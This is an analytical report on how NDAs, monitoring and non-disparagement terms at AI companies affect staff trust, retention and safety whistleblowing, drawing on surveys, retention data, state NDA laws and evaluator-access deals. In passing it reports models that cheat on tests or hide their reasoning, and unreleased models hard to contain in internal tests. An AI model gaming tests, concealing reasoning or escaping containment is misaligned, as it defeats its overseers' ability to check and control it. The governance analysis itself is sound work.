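The results may not apply well to AI researchers for other reasons. In one experiment that Siegel and colleagues mention, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Field studies have mostly taken place in call centres, where employers measure standardised work. An AI company that logs file access is mainly trying to detect theft and leaks, not measure how fast people work. Researchers may accept this more readily than call-centre workers accept being timed, particularly if they think spies are trying to steal the model weights. But they may also have more to hide,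 such as a conversation with an outside safety group that their managers might dislike.

Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies probably underestimate the effects of monitoring in real workplaces. A student who dislikes being watched can forget about it after an hour, while an employee has to keep working under the same system and could lose their job because of what it records.

### Silence after a colleague is punished

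Psychological safety is a shared belief within a team that people can admit mistakes, ask questions or disagree without being humiliated or punished. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), the Harvard management scholar Amy Edmondson reported on 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more of the things that help a team learn, such as discussing errors and asking for feedback.

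Edmondson's finding probably applies to AI teams in one respect. A safety test is only useful if someone will say so when it is badly designed, and that can mean criticising a friend's work. But Edmondson studied behaviour within teams, and an engineer who feels safe among colleagues may still be afraid to tell an executive that a model isn't ready for release.

Asking witnesses of retaliation what they would do isn't enough to establish how they behave. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people and found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would blow the whistle than to whether they did. An AI researcher who says that a colleague's dismissal has frightened everyone into silence may be sincere, but some of the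 frightened employees may still report a serious danger if they find one.

Counting reports would not settle the question either. If safety problems became more common after a dismissal, a company might receive as many reports as before even though staff were reporting a smaller share of those problems.

### OpenAI's staff after the exit agreement became public

On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement threatened departing employees' vested equity unless they promised never to criticise the company. The following Wednesday, Sam Altman, Jason Kwon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap took questions from staff about the agreement at the regular weekly meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Bloomberg relied on one anonymous person for its account of the meeting and did not report what the staff asked. The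 day after the meeting, OpenAI showed current employees the memo telling former employees that it would not cancel their equity units.

In early June, an employee who had just resigned wrote in one of OpenAI's main Slack channels that the news had left them "shocked and angered". The person added that after hearing the leadership's responses, "my trust in them has been completely broken." They tagged Altman and asked how he expected people to trust him to develop advanced AI safely when he had failed at the "much more basic task" of not threatening departing staff. CNBC quoted the message in *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024).

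This employee said the explanation made things worse. Altman had said that he did not know about the equity provision and should have. In Mayer's model, he was defending his integrity by admitting a failure of ability. This is reasonable if true, since people may forgive carelessness sooner than dishonesty. But the excuse became harder to believe once Vox published documents with the executives' signatures, and anyone who stopped believing it would now doubt the executives' integrity as well as their ability.

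OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested units did not resolve every financial fear, because the exit papers had also warned that people who didn't sign could not take part in future share sales. In late May a former employee wrote to ask whether OpenAI would ever exclude people from sales, saying that he and others needed answers before they "can feel safe from retaliation".

The documents of Aestas, a company OpenAI had set up to manage the share sales, contained another worrying term. It allowed the company to buy out anyone who had left, at any time, for the "fair market value" of their interest. Former employees said that whenever they received units, they had to tell the US tax authority that the grant's fair market value was $0, and they asked whether they could therefore lose everything. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0.

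OpenAI tried to reassure staff with a document about how its share sales worked. It also told CNBC that it had offered all eligible current and former employees the same price, regardless of what they signed when they left. But CNBC found that in at least two sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps technology workers sell private shares, told CNBC that treating former employees as opponents can hurt the morale of those who stay, because "employees are going to become ex-employees".

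It's hard to say how many people at OpenAI felt the same way as the resigning employee. Someone who has just quit is likely to be angrier than the average colleague, and people with no complaints had little reason to send internal messages to a reporter.

There is also no good measure of trust before the scandal. Most employees signed a letter supporting Altman when the board removed him in November 2023, which suggests they trusted him. But they also had a financial reason to want the company back to normal, because OpenAI held a share sale between that November and the following March. Some may have joined their colleagues in signing without trusting Altman much.

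### Smaller staff meetings at Google and Meta

Google used to hold a weekly all-staff meeting, known as TGIF, where employees could vote on which questions to put to executives. In a leaked email of 15 November 2019, chief executive Sundar Pichai announced that the meeting would become monthly, partly because of "a coordinated effort" to share its contents with outsiders. He said this had made the meeting less useful for "candid conversations on important topics", according to Fox Business' *Leaks prompt Google CEO to cut down on meetings, leaked email says*.

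Google had already tried a milder measure. 9to5Google (2019) reported that the company had restricted playback of recordings of the meetings after some leaked. This could make copying harder, but an employee could still take notes or record the live broadcast on a phone.

Pichai gave two other reasons in the email, which is reproduced in GoogleWatchBlog's *Google TGIF* (2019). Some people came to hear about products and strategy while others wanted answers on other subjects, and he thought the meeting served neither group well. The share of staff watching in any given week had also fallen from 80% a decade earlier to about 25%, and more were taking part in meetings for their own office or product area.

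The audience figures are among the few measurements in this history, but they measure attendance, not trust. Employees may have stopped watching because they no longer expected honest answers. They may also have stopped because the meetings took place at night in their time zone, or because most of the discussion at a company of more than 100,000 people had nothing to do with their work. The long decline suggests that leaks were not the only reason for the change.

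The new format makes more sense as a response to public controversy than as protection for trade secrets. The Washington Post reported that the monthly meetings would focus on "product and business strategy", the subjects a competitor would most like to hear about. Pichai would have had more reason to remove those subjects if he had mainly feared industrial espionage. He described losing a place to talk frankly about contentious questions, and the change gave staff fewer occasions to raise them.

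Meta had a similar motive in early 2025 when it stopped letting employees vote on questions for Mark Zuckerberg and ended the side chat at staff meetings. His complaint that everything he said leaked is direct evidence that he did not expect staff to keep his remarks private, but it does not show whether employees trusted him less afterwards.

The vote had also let employees see how common their worries were. If a question about a safety decision got thousands of votes, anyone worried about that decision knew that many colleagues were too. Without the vote, each of them may assume they are alone, which makes asking the question more frightening. The side chat had similarly let colleagues back up an awkward point as soon as somebody made it.

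Leaks gave both chief executives a good reason to say less. But employees who never leaked anything, who were the great majority of the audience at Google, also lost their chance to ask questions.

### Fear at OpenAI in autumn 2026

Three members of OpenAI's safety team whom the company dismissed in autumn 2026 wrote that communications about the case were making current employees "afraid to speak", Forlini reported. One of them, Jasmine Wang, said the message to staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns.

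The three had worked at OpenAI long enough to know its culture, and presumably still had friends there. But they had an obvious interest in describing the dismissals as harmful, and had been out of the office for about a week. Forlini described a continuing debate about the dismissals inside the company, so some staff were still discussing them. But those staff may have been the ones with the least to lose, such as people with other job offers.

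In AIWI's anonymous survey, some AI company employees said they expected subtle punishment for using official channels. The survey was informal and predates these dismissals, so it can't show whether fear rose afterwards. Measuring that would require asking a representative group of staff the same questions before and after the dismissals.

### Clarity, stated reasons and even enforcement

Many employees do not know what their confidentiality rules require. In *Keeping Trade Secrets Secret*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Hannah writes that many employees in his study remembered signing some kind of agreement when they joined but could not recall any details. Many also knew their employer had access restrictions and handling procedures but did not really understand them. He recommends explaining the rules once newcomers have settled in or, if they will see sensitive information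 immediately, at orientation and again later. Most researchers at a frontier AI company would need the second approach.

A rule that nobody explained can do a lot of damage to trust when employees discover it. OpenAI's staff learned from a news site what would happen to their equity if they left. Some might have accepted milder terms if a manager had explained them on their first day, and others would have negotiated or gone to work elsewhere. Managers would probably be embarrassed to explain the actual terms to new recruits, which is a good reason to require them to do so.

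Clear rules are especially important when confidentiality conflicts with someone's job. *Why and How Do Employees Break and Bend Confidential Information Protection Rules?* examines employees who face this conflict and must follow the rules, break them or reconcile the two demands. Tomek Korbak, one of the three people OpenAI dismissed, was its technical contact for an outside evaluator. He had to answer enough questions to do his job well, but he could lose it for answering too many. Colleagues who have seen what happened to him may refuse to answer anything without written approval, so vague rules can also slow honest cooperation with evaluators.

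The reason a company gives for monitoring also seems to matter. Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of −0.20 between monitoring and employees' attitudes when the stated purpose was to judge performance or prevent losses. The correlation was 0.05 when the purpose was safety or record-keeping, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Monitoring with no stated purpose had the most negative correlation, −0.27, but this came from only three samples with 432 people, and the true correlation could be zero.

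An AI company could tell staff that its access log protects model weights from foreign spies, or that it helps to catch people who talk to reporters. Staff would probably accept the first explanation more readily, but only until the company used the log to find out who had told a newspaper about a skipped test. They would then have reason to doubt the company's next explanation too. The company would be safer stating both purposes at the start, and saying who can search the log and who has to approve a search.

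Researchers who advise employers on secrecy also think rules are not enough. According to strategy+business' *Listen Do You Want to Know a Secret*, employees tend to see access limits and confidentiality agreements as confusing, invasive or heavy-handed, and managers should explain why secrecy matters to the company's strategy. This is sensible advice, but a manager would find it much easier to explain why nobody may discuss model weights in a café than why nobody may tell the board about weak security.

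There is less evidence on enforcement. Hannah found that the effects of both kinds of procedure depended on how much enforcement employees perceived, but this finding does not cover whether the enforcement was fair. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a summary of earlier research, reports that monitoring tends to hurt job satisfaction more when employers use it to punish people, and has worse effects when it is continuous or unpredictable.

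There is a strong argument that uneven enforcement destroys trust. Suppose ten researchers regularly send draft safety ideas to friends at universities, and the company dismisses only the one who complained to the board. The other nine learn that the company tolerates the practice until it wants to dismiss someone. They can't protect themselves by following the rule as everyone understands it, so they will probably stop sharing drafts, stop complaining to the board, or both. If the company had warned all ten when it first saw a draft go out, they might have grumbled about the rule, but they would have known how to avoid dismissal.

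## Effects on retention

Retention is the share of employees still at a company after a given time. Disclosure restrictions could lower it by driving out people who want to speak out, or raise it by making leaving harder.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people respond when they are unhappy with an organisation. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. If a company blocks voice, its unhappy employees can only leave or stay silent, and many will choose whichever does them less harm.

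### Why the same rule can push people out or hold them in

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at their own companies. If a company punished people for this, researchers with other job offers would probably leave, while those who need the company to sponsor a visa might stay and say nothing.

Some employees leave so that they can speak publicly. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and planned to join METR, writing that he wanted to "work from the outside to ensure the public is informed" (Lawson, 2026, *Former Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Race Could Become 'Uncontrollable'*). A non-disparagement clause makes leaving for this reason much less attractive. OpenAI's old exit papers let people keep their vested equity only if they promised never to criticise the company. This hardly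 affected engineers who just wanted a better-paid job, but anyone who left to warn the public could lose millions of dollars.

Excluding former employees from share sales is a broader deterrent, because it makes leaving expensive whatever the person plans to say afterwards. NDAs can also discourage people from leaving by hiding what other employers are like. An engineer who can't find out whether a rival treats its safety staff better may decide not to risk moving. One person quoted in the Financial Times' *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021) called this a "switching cost".

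Disclosure restrictions can push some employees to leave and others to stay, with no net change in attrition. Suppose 150 people a year leave a company of 1,000. A new restriction drives out 20 more who wanted to speak out, while 20 who would have left stay to protect their equity. Attrition is still 15%, but fewer of the remaining employees are willing to speak out.

### How many people stay

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers. It found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still at the company two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures are already old, since the Anthropic group joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

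If the same share of people leaves each year, two-year retention of 80% at Anthropic and 67% at OpenAI corresponds to yearly attrition of about 11% (1 − √0.80) and 18% (1 − √0.67). If each company hired 1,000 people, OpenAI would lose 130 more of them than Anthropic within two years. After four years at the same rates, Anthropic would still have 640 and OpenAI about 450.

SignalFire took its data from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may forget to update. A profile usually doesn't show whether someone resigned or lost their job. This particularly affects the figure for Meta, which cut about 21,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, because SignalFire could not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of its workforce. SignalFire also doesn't say how many people it counted. If Anthropic's group had 150 people, the decisions of only three would account for its lead over DeepMind.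 The gap with OpenAI is much harder to attribute to chance.

Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reported how many people each company hired for every one who left.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied yearly attrition | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
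|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

Zeki's ratios divide hires by departures, so they depend on hiring as well as retention. If two companies with 1,000 staff each lose 100 people a year, but one hires 200 and the other hires 2,000, their ratios are 2 and 20. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2, which could reflect more departures, slower hiring, or both.

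Zeki also estimated that research and engineering headcount grew by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, which allows a rough conversion of its hiring ratios into annual departure rates. Growth is hires minus departures, so at 22 hires per departure Anthropic would lose about 7% of its starting headcount in a year (152 ÷ 21), or 4% of its average headcount. The same calculation gives 21% and 14% for OpenAI. These estimates combine average growth since 2022 with ratios for 2025, and they make retention look better at fast-growing companies because few people leave in their first months. Anthropic's estimated retention is still much better than OpenAI's, as SignalFire also found.

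SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* gives a different picture from Zeki's figures. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were growing their engineering teams only two to three times faster than they were losing people. It covers engineers, while Zeki's figures also include research scientists, so neither result refutes the other. Which company appears to keep its staff may therefore depend heavily on which employees are counted.

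The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in November 2026 that the median Anthropic employee had been there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Rapid hiring alone could produce a median this short, even without high turnover. If headcount grows by 152% a year and nobody leaves, half the staff will have joined within the past nine months (ln 2 ÷ ln 2.52 ≈ 0.75 years).

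Some losses look more ordinary as yearly rates. Nolan describes heavy losses from the team behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Thirteen of the 2021 paper's 29 authors have left. That is about 11% a year over five years, the same as SignalFire's figure for Anthropic.

### What safety staff said when they left

Company-wide retention rates could hide the loss of much of a small safety team. In May 2024, OpenAI lost both leaders of its superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, left to start his own company, and Jan Leike went to Anthropic. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products", as Machine Brief reports. John Schulman, another co-founder who worked on alignment, followed Leike to Anthropic in August.

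Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in spring 2024, told Fortune that August that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of highly capable AI and only about 16 remained. That is a far higher rate of loss than 18% a year. But it is one former employee's estimate, and in a group of 30, a few friends leaving together can change the rate a lot.

The departing employees gave different reasons. Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities. Schulman said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Sutskever publicly expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe AI. But he left three days before Vox revealed the exit agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether he was free to express doubt.

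Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for highly capable AI, came closest to blaming a disclosure restriction for his departure. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about, though he thought some limits on publishing were reasonable for a company. His account fits Hirschman's prediction that people whose voice is limited will leave, but he also wanted more independence and more time for his own research.

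Lilian Weng's career fits less easily with the view that safety staff are fleeing OpenAI. She led its safety systems work before leaving in late 2024 and co-founding the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. In summer 2026 she left the start-up, saying that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health. Days later The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI that helps build better AI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

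Anthropic has also had public resignations, despite its high retention. Jacob Coxon said in his September warning that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Shaya Zarkesh, an engineer who joined in October 2024 and built up a research infrastructure team, left around September 2026 and explained why three months later.

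Zarkesh wrote that he was no longer sure the world was better off because Anthropic existed, according to *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In his view, people who believe their company is the most responsible one can justify almost anything that keeps it ahead. He also described an unwritten expectation that staff think the worst of competitors, especially OpenAI. Employees might find it hard to speak against that expectation, but it isn't a disclosure restriction, and he did not say that such a restriction made him leave.

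These statements come from a small and unusual group, since most people leave without publishing a letter. Those who still hold shares or want a reference have reason to omit their complaints. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 also count as departures in any retention figure, although they did not choose to leave.

### Pay, share sales and rival employers

OpenAI's exit agreement probably does not explain why it kept fewer people than Anthropic. Most staff learned about the threat to their equity only in May 2024, when much of the period SignalFire studied was over, so they could not have resented it before then. Anthropic also had non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, which it did not renounce until that July.

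Pay is a simpler explanation. Anthropic pays more than any other AI company, including OpenAI, according to The Next Web. TechRepublic reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not match the enormous offers Meta made to a few researchers, but the two reports are compatible if Anthropic pays most of its staff well. Shares may matter even more than salaries. Fore (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's planned stock market listing could bring unprecedented wealth to its more than 2,500 employees. Few people would leave just before the listing if they would lose unvested shares.

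Anthropic listed in November at $83 a share. Staff at newly listed companies typically have to wait several months before they can sell their shares. If departures from Anthropic rise in 2027, the most likely reason will be that employees can afford to leave, even if the company hasn't changed its rules about what they may say.

Rival employers also differ in how hard they make it to leave. Fortune (2025) reported that competitors were using very high pay to keep AI researchers, along with strict noncompetes, which forbid people to join a rival for a set time. California does not enforce noncompetes against ordinary employees, but British courts can, which may have helped DeepMind's London headquarters keep people in the years SignalFire measured. SignalFire (2026) also found that technology hiring had stalled at 75% of its pre-pandemic level, so a recruiter at an AI company may have far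 fewer places to go than a star researcher.

Axios adds that top researchers care about access to computing power and influence over what a company builds. Others want to run their own companies. In August 2026, Google's long-time chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three colleagues to start one.

The most direct link between a disclosure restriction and departures is at DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had toughened its internal review of research papers and imposed a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's hiring and departure figures worsened around the same time. Many researchers had joined to do open-ended science and build a public reputation, so some may plausibly have left because of the new rules.

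But DeepMind was also moving people from open-ended research to its Gemini products. Current and former staff told Nolan about low morale, rivals' cash offers and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Of the people who left in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. All three also keep valuable methods secret, so most of those people probably weren't looking for freedom to publish.

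Disputes over safety also make it hard to isolate the effect of disclosure policy on retention. A company that tests its models inadequately has more to hide, so it may restrict speech more tightly and also lose more safety researchers, even if no one leaves because of the restrictions. Leike would presumably still have disagreed with OpenAI's priorities if the company had let him publish everything.

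Departures can defeat the purpose of secrecy, whatever their cause. Researchers who join a competitor take what they know with them, even if a contract forbids them to share it. Apple, which has lost more than 400 employees to OpenAI, is suing the company, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. If a restriction drives even a few senior researchers to a rival, their employer could lose more secrets than the restriction protects.

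### What happened when US states limited NDAs

Between 2018 and 2020, thirteen US states passed laws that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide harassment, discrimination and other unlawful conduct. Individual companies did not choose these changes, so researchers could compare workplaces in those states with workplaces elsewhere.

In *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr used millions of workers' reviews on Glassdoor to study laws on nondisclosure agreements in California, New Jersey and Illinois. The average employer's rating fell by about 6%, mostly because low-rated companies' ratings fell further, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and reviewers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" but no more under "Pros". They also gave management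 6% more advice and hid less about their identities. An earlier version, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), also found more work-related complaints to federal agencies.

NDAs had therefore discouraged workers from saying many things. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found a similar change in the press. After the laws, companies received more coverage, particularly about legal issues and social responsibility, and the tone became more negative. Neither study measured whether people stayed in their jobs.

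deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, did measure it, in an early draft that covers all thirteen states. They compared a company's staff in states that passed a law with the same company's staff in states that did not. If turnover fell by two points in the first group and by one in the second, they would attribute the extra one-point fall to the law. This method is called difference-in-differences.

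Yearly turnover fell by an estimated 1.08 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.3 to 1.9) from an average of 22.5%. At a company with 5,000 staff, that would mean keeping about 54 more people a year. This is evidence that, on average, broad NDAs cause more departures than they prevent.

The proposed explanation is that employers who could no longer hide bad conditions had to improve them. Workplace injuries and employment violations did fall after the laws took effect, and companies filled vacancies about 2% faster. An AI company might react the same way. If staff could safely reveal that managers had skipped a safety test, managers would have more reason to run it, and a researcher who cared about the test would have less reason to leave.

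The result may not apply to AI companies. The state laws concern unlawful conduct, while much of what worries AI safety staff is legal. Hiring sped up only in lower-skilled jobs, perhaps because highly skilled applicants already have other ways to learn about an employer. That would apply especially to AI researchers, who all seem to know someone at each rival company. The draft shows that hiring times in the two groups of states moved together before the laws, but it doesn't show whether turnover did.

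Many other studies of NDAs can't separate their effects from those of the terms that come with them. Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi (2024) found that companies tend to use an NDA either alone or with a noncompete and bans on recruiting colleagues and soliciting clients. Workers with all four restrictions earned less than those with only an NDA. A noncompete restricts job moves directly, so if workers with all four change jobs less often, the NDA may play no part. The state laws avoid this problem because they changed the NDAs themselves.

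### A study that could settle the question

In May 2024, OpenAI said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement. This seems like a good place to start studying how such restrictions affect retention. Researchers could compare departures from OpenAI in the year before and the year after the announcement with departures from its rivals over the same months.

A comparison of departures from OpenAI and its rivals would be hard to trust. Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week that the agreement became public. Staff also learned of the threat to their equity at almost the same time as the company withdrew it, so some may have left out of anger and others because their equity was finally safe. The rivals were also hiring OpenAI's staff, which makes them an imperfect comparison.

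A single company is probably also too small to study reliably. At a company with 2,000 employees and 15% attrition, about 300 people leave in a typical year, and chance alone moves that number by around 16 (√(2,000 × 0.15 × 0.85)). Comparing two such years could reliably detect only changes of at least about 45 people, or 2.2 percentage points. The comparison would miss an effect as small as the one deHaan and colleagues found, and so would a study of a 30-person safety team.

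A law that applied to several companies would give researchers more people to study and a better comparison. If Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, for example, researchers could compare retention in each company's American offices with retention in its London office, before and after the law changed. The offices would have the same chief executive, share price and public scandals. Companies could also run an experiment by giving randomly chosen teams, a year before the others, a simple way to get written permission to talk to outside evaluators.

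The researchers would need personnel records to separate resignations from dismissals. They should also examine people with a lot of vested equity separately, because an average across all staff could hide two opposing effects. Hirschman's framework predicts that removing a threat to equity will make those people more likely to leave, while removing a limit on speech will make people with safety concerns more likely to stay.

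Interpreting a change in departures also requires data on internal safety reports. If fewer people leave and reports increase, staff are probably raising concerns instead of quitting. If departures and reports both fall, the company may have fixed its problems, or staff may have stopped talking about them. Anonymous surveys and interviews with former employees whom the company has released from disclosure restrictions could help distinguish between these two explanations.

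## The case for treating workplace information control as AI governance

Nearly every company restricts what its staff may say, and governments mostly leave these restrictions to general contract and employment law. Some people think governments should not do this for AI companies, because what their staff know may affect everyone's safety. They want disclosure restrictions to be part of AI governance, meaning the laws and institutions that shape how companies build and use AI.

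Their argument has five premises:

1. AI companies hold facts that bear on severe risks to the public.
2. Required reports, outside evaluators and subpoenas miss some of those facts.
3. Disclosure restrictions keep staff from supplying the rest.
4. Governments and the public would make better decisions if they had these facts.
5. The law can contain the costs of disclosure by limiting who receives it.

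The case for public rules on disclosure restrictions also assumes, though supporters seldom say so, that companies won't loosen the restrictions enough by themselves. This is probably true, because when an employee reveals a problem, the company suffers the embarrassment and other people get most of the benefit. Companies therefore have reason to permit less disclosure than would be best for everyone. OpenAI released former employees from its non-disparagement clause only after a journalist exposed it. Anthropic began removing similar terms from its severance agreements on 1 June 2024, two weeks after that exposure, according to a co-founder's statement that AIWI cites.

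### The Right to Warn letter

Much of the argument comes from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar, published on 4 June 2024. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing in particular to warn about at his current or former employers. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

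The signatories wrote that AI companies know a lot about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell civil society. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
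2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise these concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise these concerns with the public too, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

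Under the fourth principle, the signatories accept that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first once their company has one. Until then, they want staff to remain free to go to the public. A company could therefore avoid most public disclosures of its secrets by building a channel that works. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, two signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, described getting companies to build such channels as the letter's main purpose.

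The letter asked for voluntary commitments, not a law. Three months later, Saunders (2024) went further, telling a US Senate committee that he supported an independent oversight body and mandatory transparency. He said he had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer believed that AI companies would make responsible decisions on their own.

### Facts that only insiders have

Even the companies accept that they have important safety information that outsiders lack. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

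The gap between what AI companies and outsiders know may be growing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Outsiders can experiment with released models. If the most capable models are never released, outsiders will know only what the company or its staff reveal about them.

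Legislators can write general laws about AI risks without leaked memos, because anyone can read about models that cheat on tests or hide their reasoning. They can require companies to test their models for bioweapons risk, for example, without knowing the result of any test. But a regulator deciding whether to delay one model's release would need to know how that model did.

### The White House accord

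On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control it calls for. Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment while the company trains and uses it. An internal team should check that those controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also check them. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes the problems.

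If all four layers worked, staff would have much less to add. For example, if managers skip a test, the internal team should notice. If it doesn't, the outside auditor should, and either should tell the directors. The design is sensible, and companies in other industries use similar ones.

But the information mostly stays inside the company. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it allows that governments might eventually make the measures law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four layers protects an employee who tells a regulator that the others have failed.

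### What invited evaluators can find out

The companies' separate promises to admit outside evaluators could do more than the accord to close the gap. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both said they would welcome evaluators with access like an employee's. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that outside experts responded within days with a Hinton-backed letter setting conditions for the arrangement.

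Anthropic began giving a METR team internal access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. People with this access could learn far more about a company than a regulator who reads its published framework.

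OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. METR's first assessment will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

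Under one of the terms, Apollo may not publish information based on its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers cancelled a test because it would have delayed a launch. If the records show only that nobody ran the test, Apollo can report that it didn't happen, but can report the reason only if OpenAI formally confirms it.

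OpenAI has a reasonable motive for this rule, since an engineer can misremember a meeting and an evaluator can misunderstand the engineer. The terms are also fairer than they might have been, as OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

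An evaluator can also miss a fact because the company has asked it to examine something else. METR's study of the Hugging Face breach left open whether the breach was part of a broader pattern, according to a letter to OpenAI published by Rep. Casar's office. OpenAI says the German wiki incident was unrelated. It may be right, but METR couldn't assess that without knowing about the wiki, and some people at OpenAI already knew about it. This is probably the clearest documented case of an invited evaluator lacking a relevant fact that insiders had.

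Subpoenas have a different weakness, because investigators have to know what to ask for. By early October 2026, California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission were both investigating AI companies, as Nolan reported, but only after incidents over the summer had become public. An insider could have told them months earlier which documents to demand.

Staff would still need protection even if audits improved. The case for disclosure by staff would be weaker if a law required companies to admit evaluators whom the government chooses, with no limits on what they may see or publish. But auditors learn a lot by interviewing people, and an engineer who fears dismissal will tell an auditor as little as possible.

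### Staff who speak anyway

Many AI company employees talk about AI risk in public, which may seem at odds with the claim that restrictions silence them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Some added comments in a personal capacity, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

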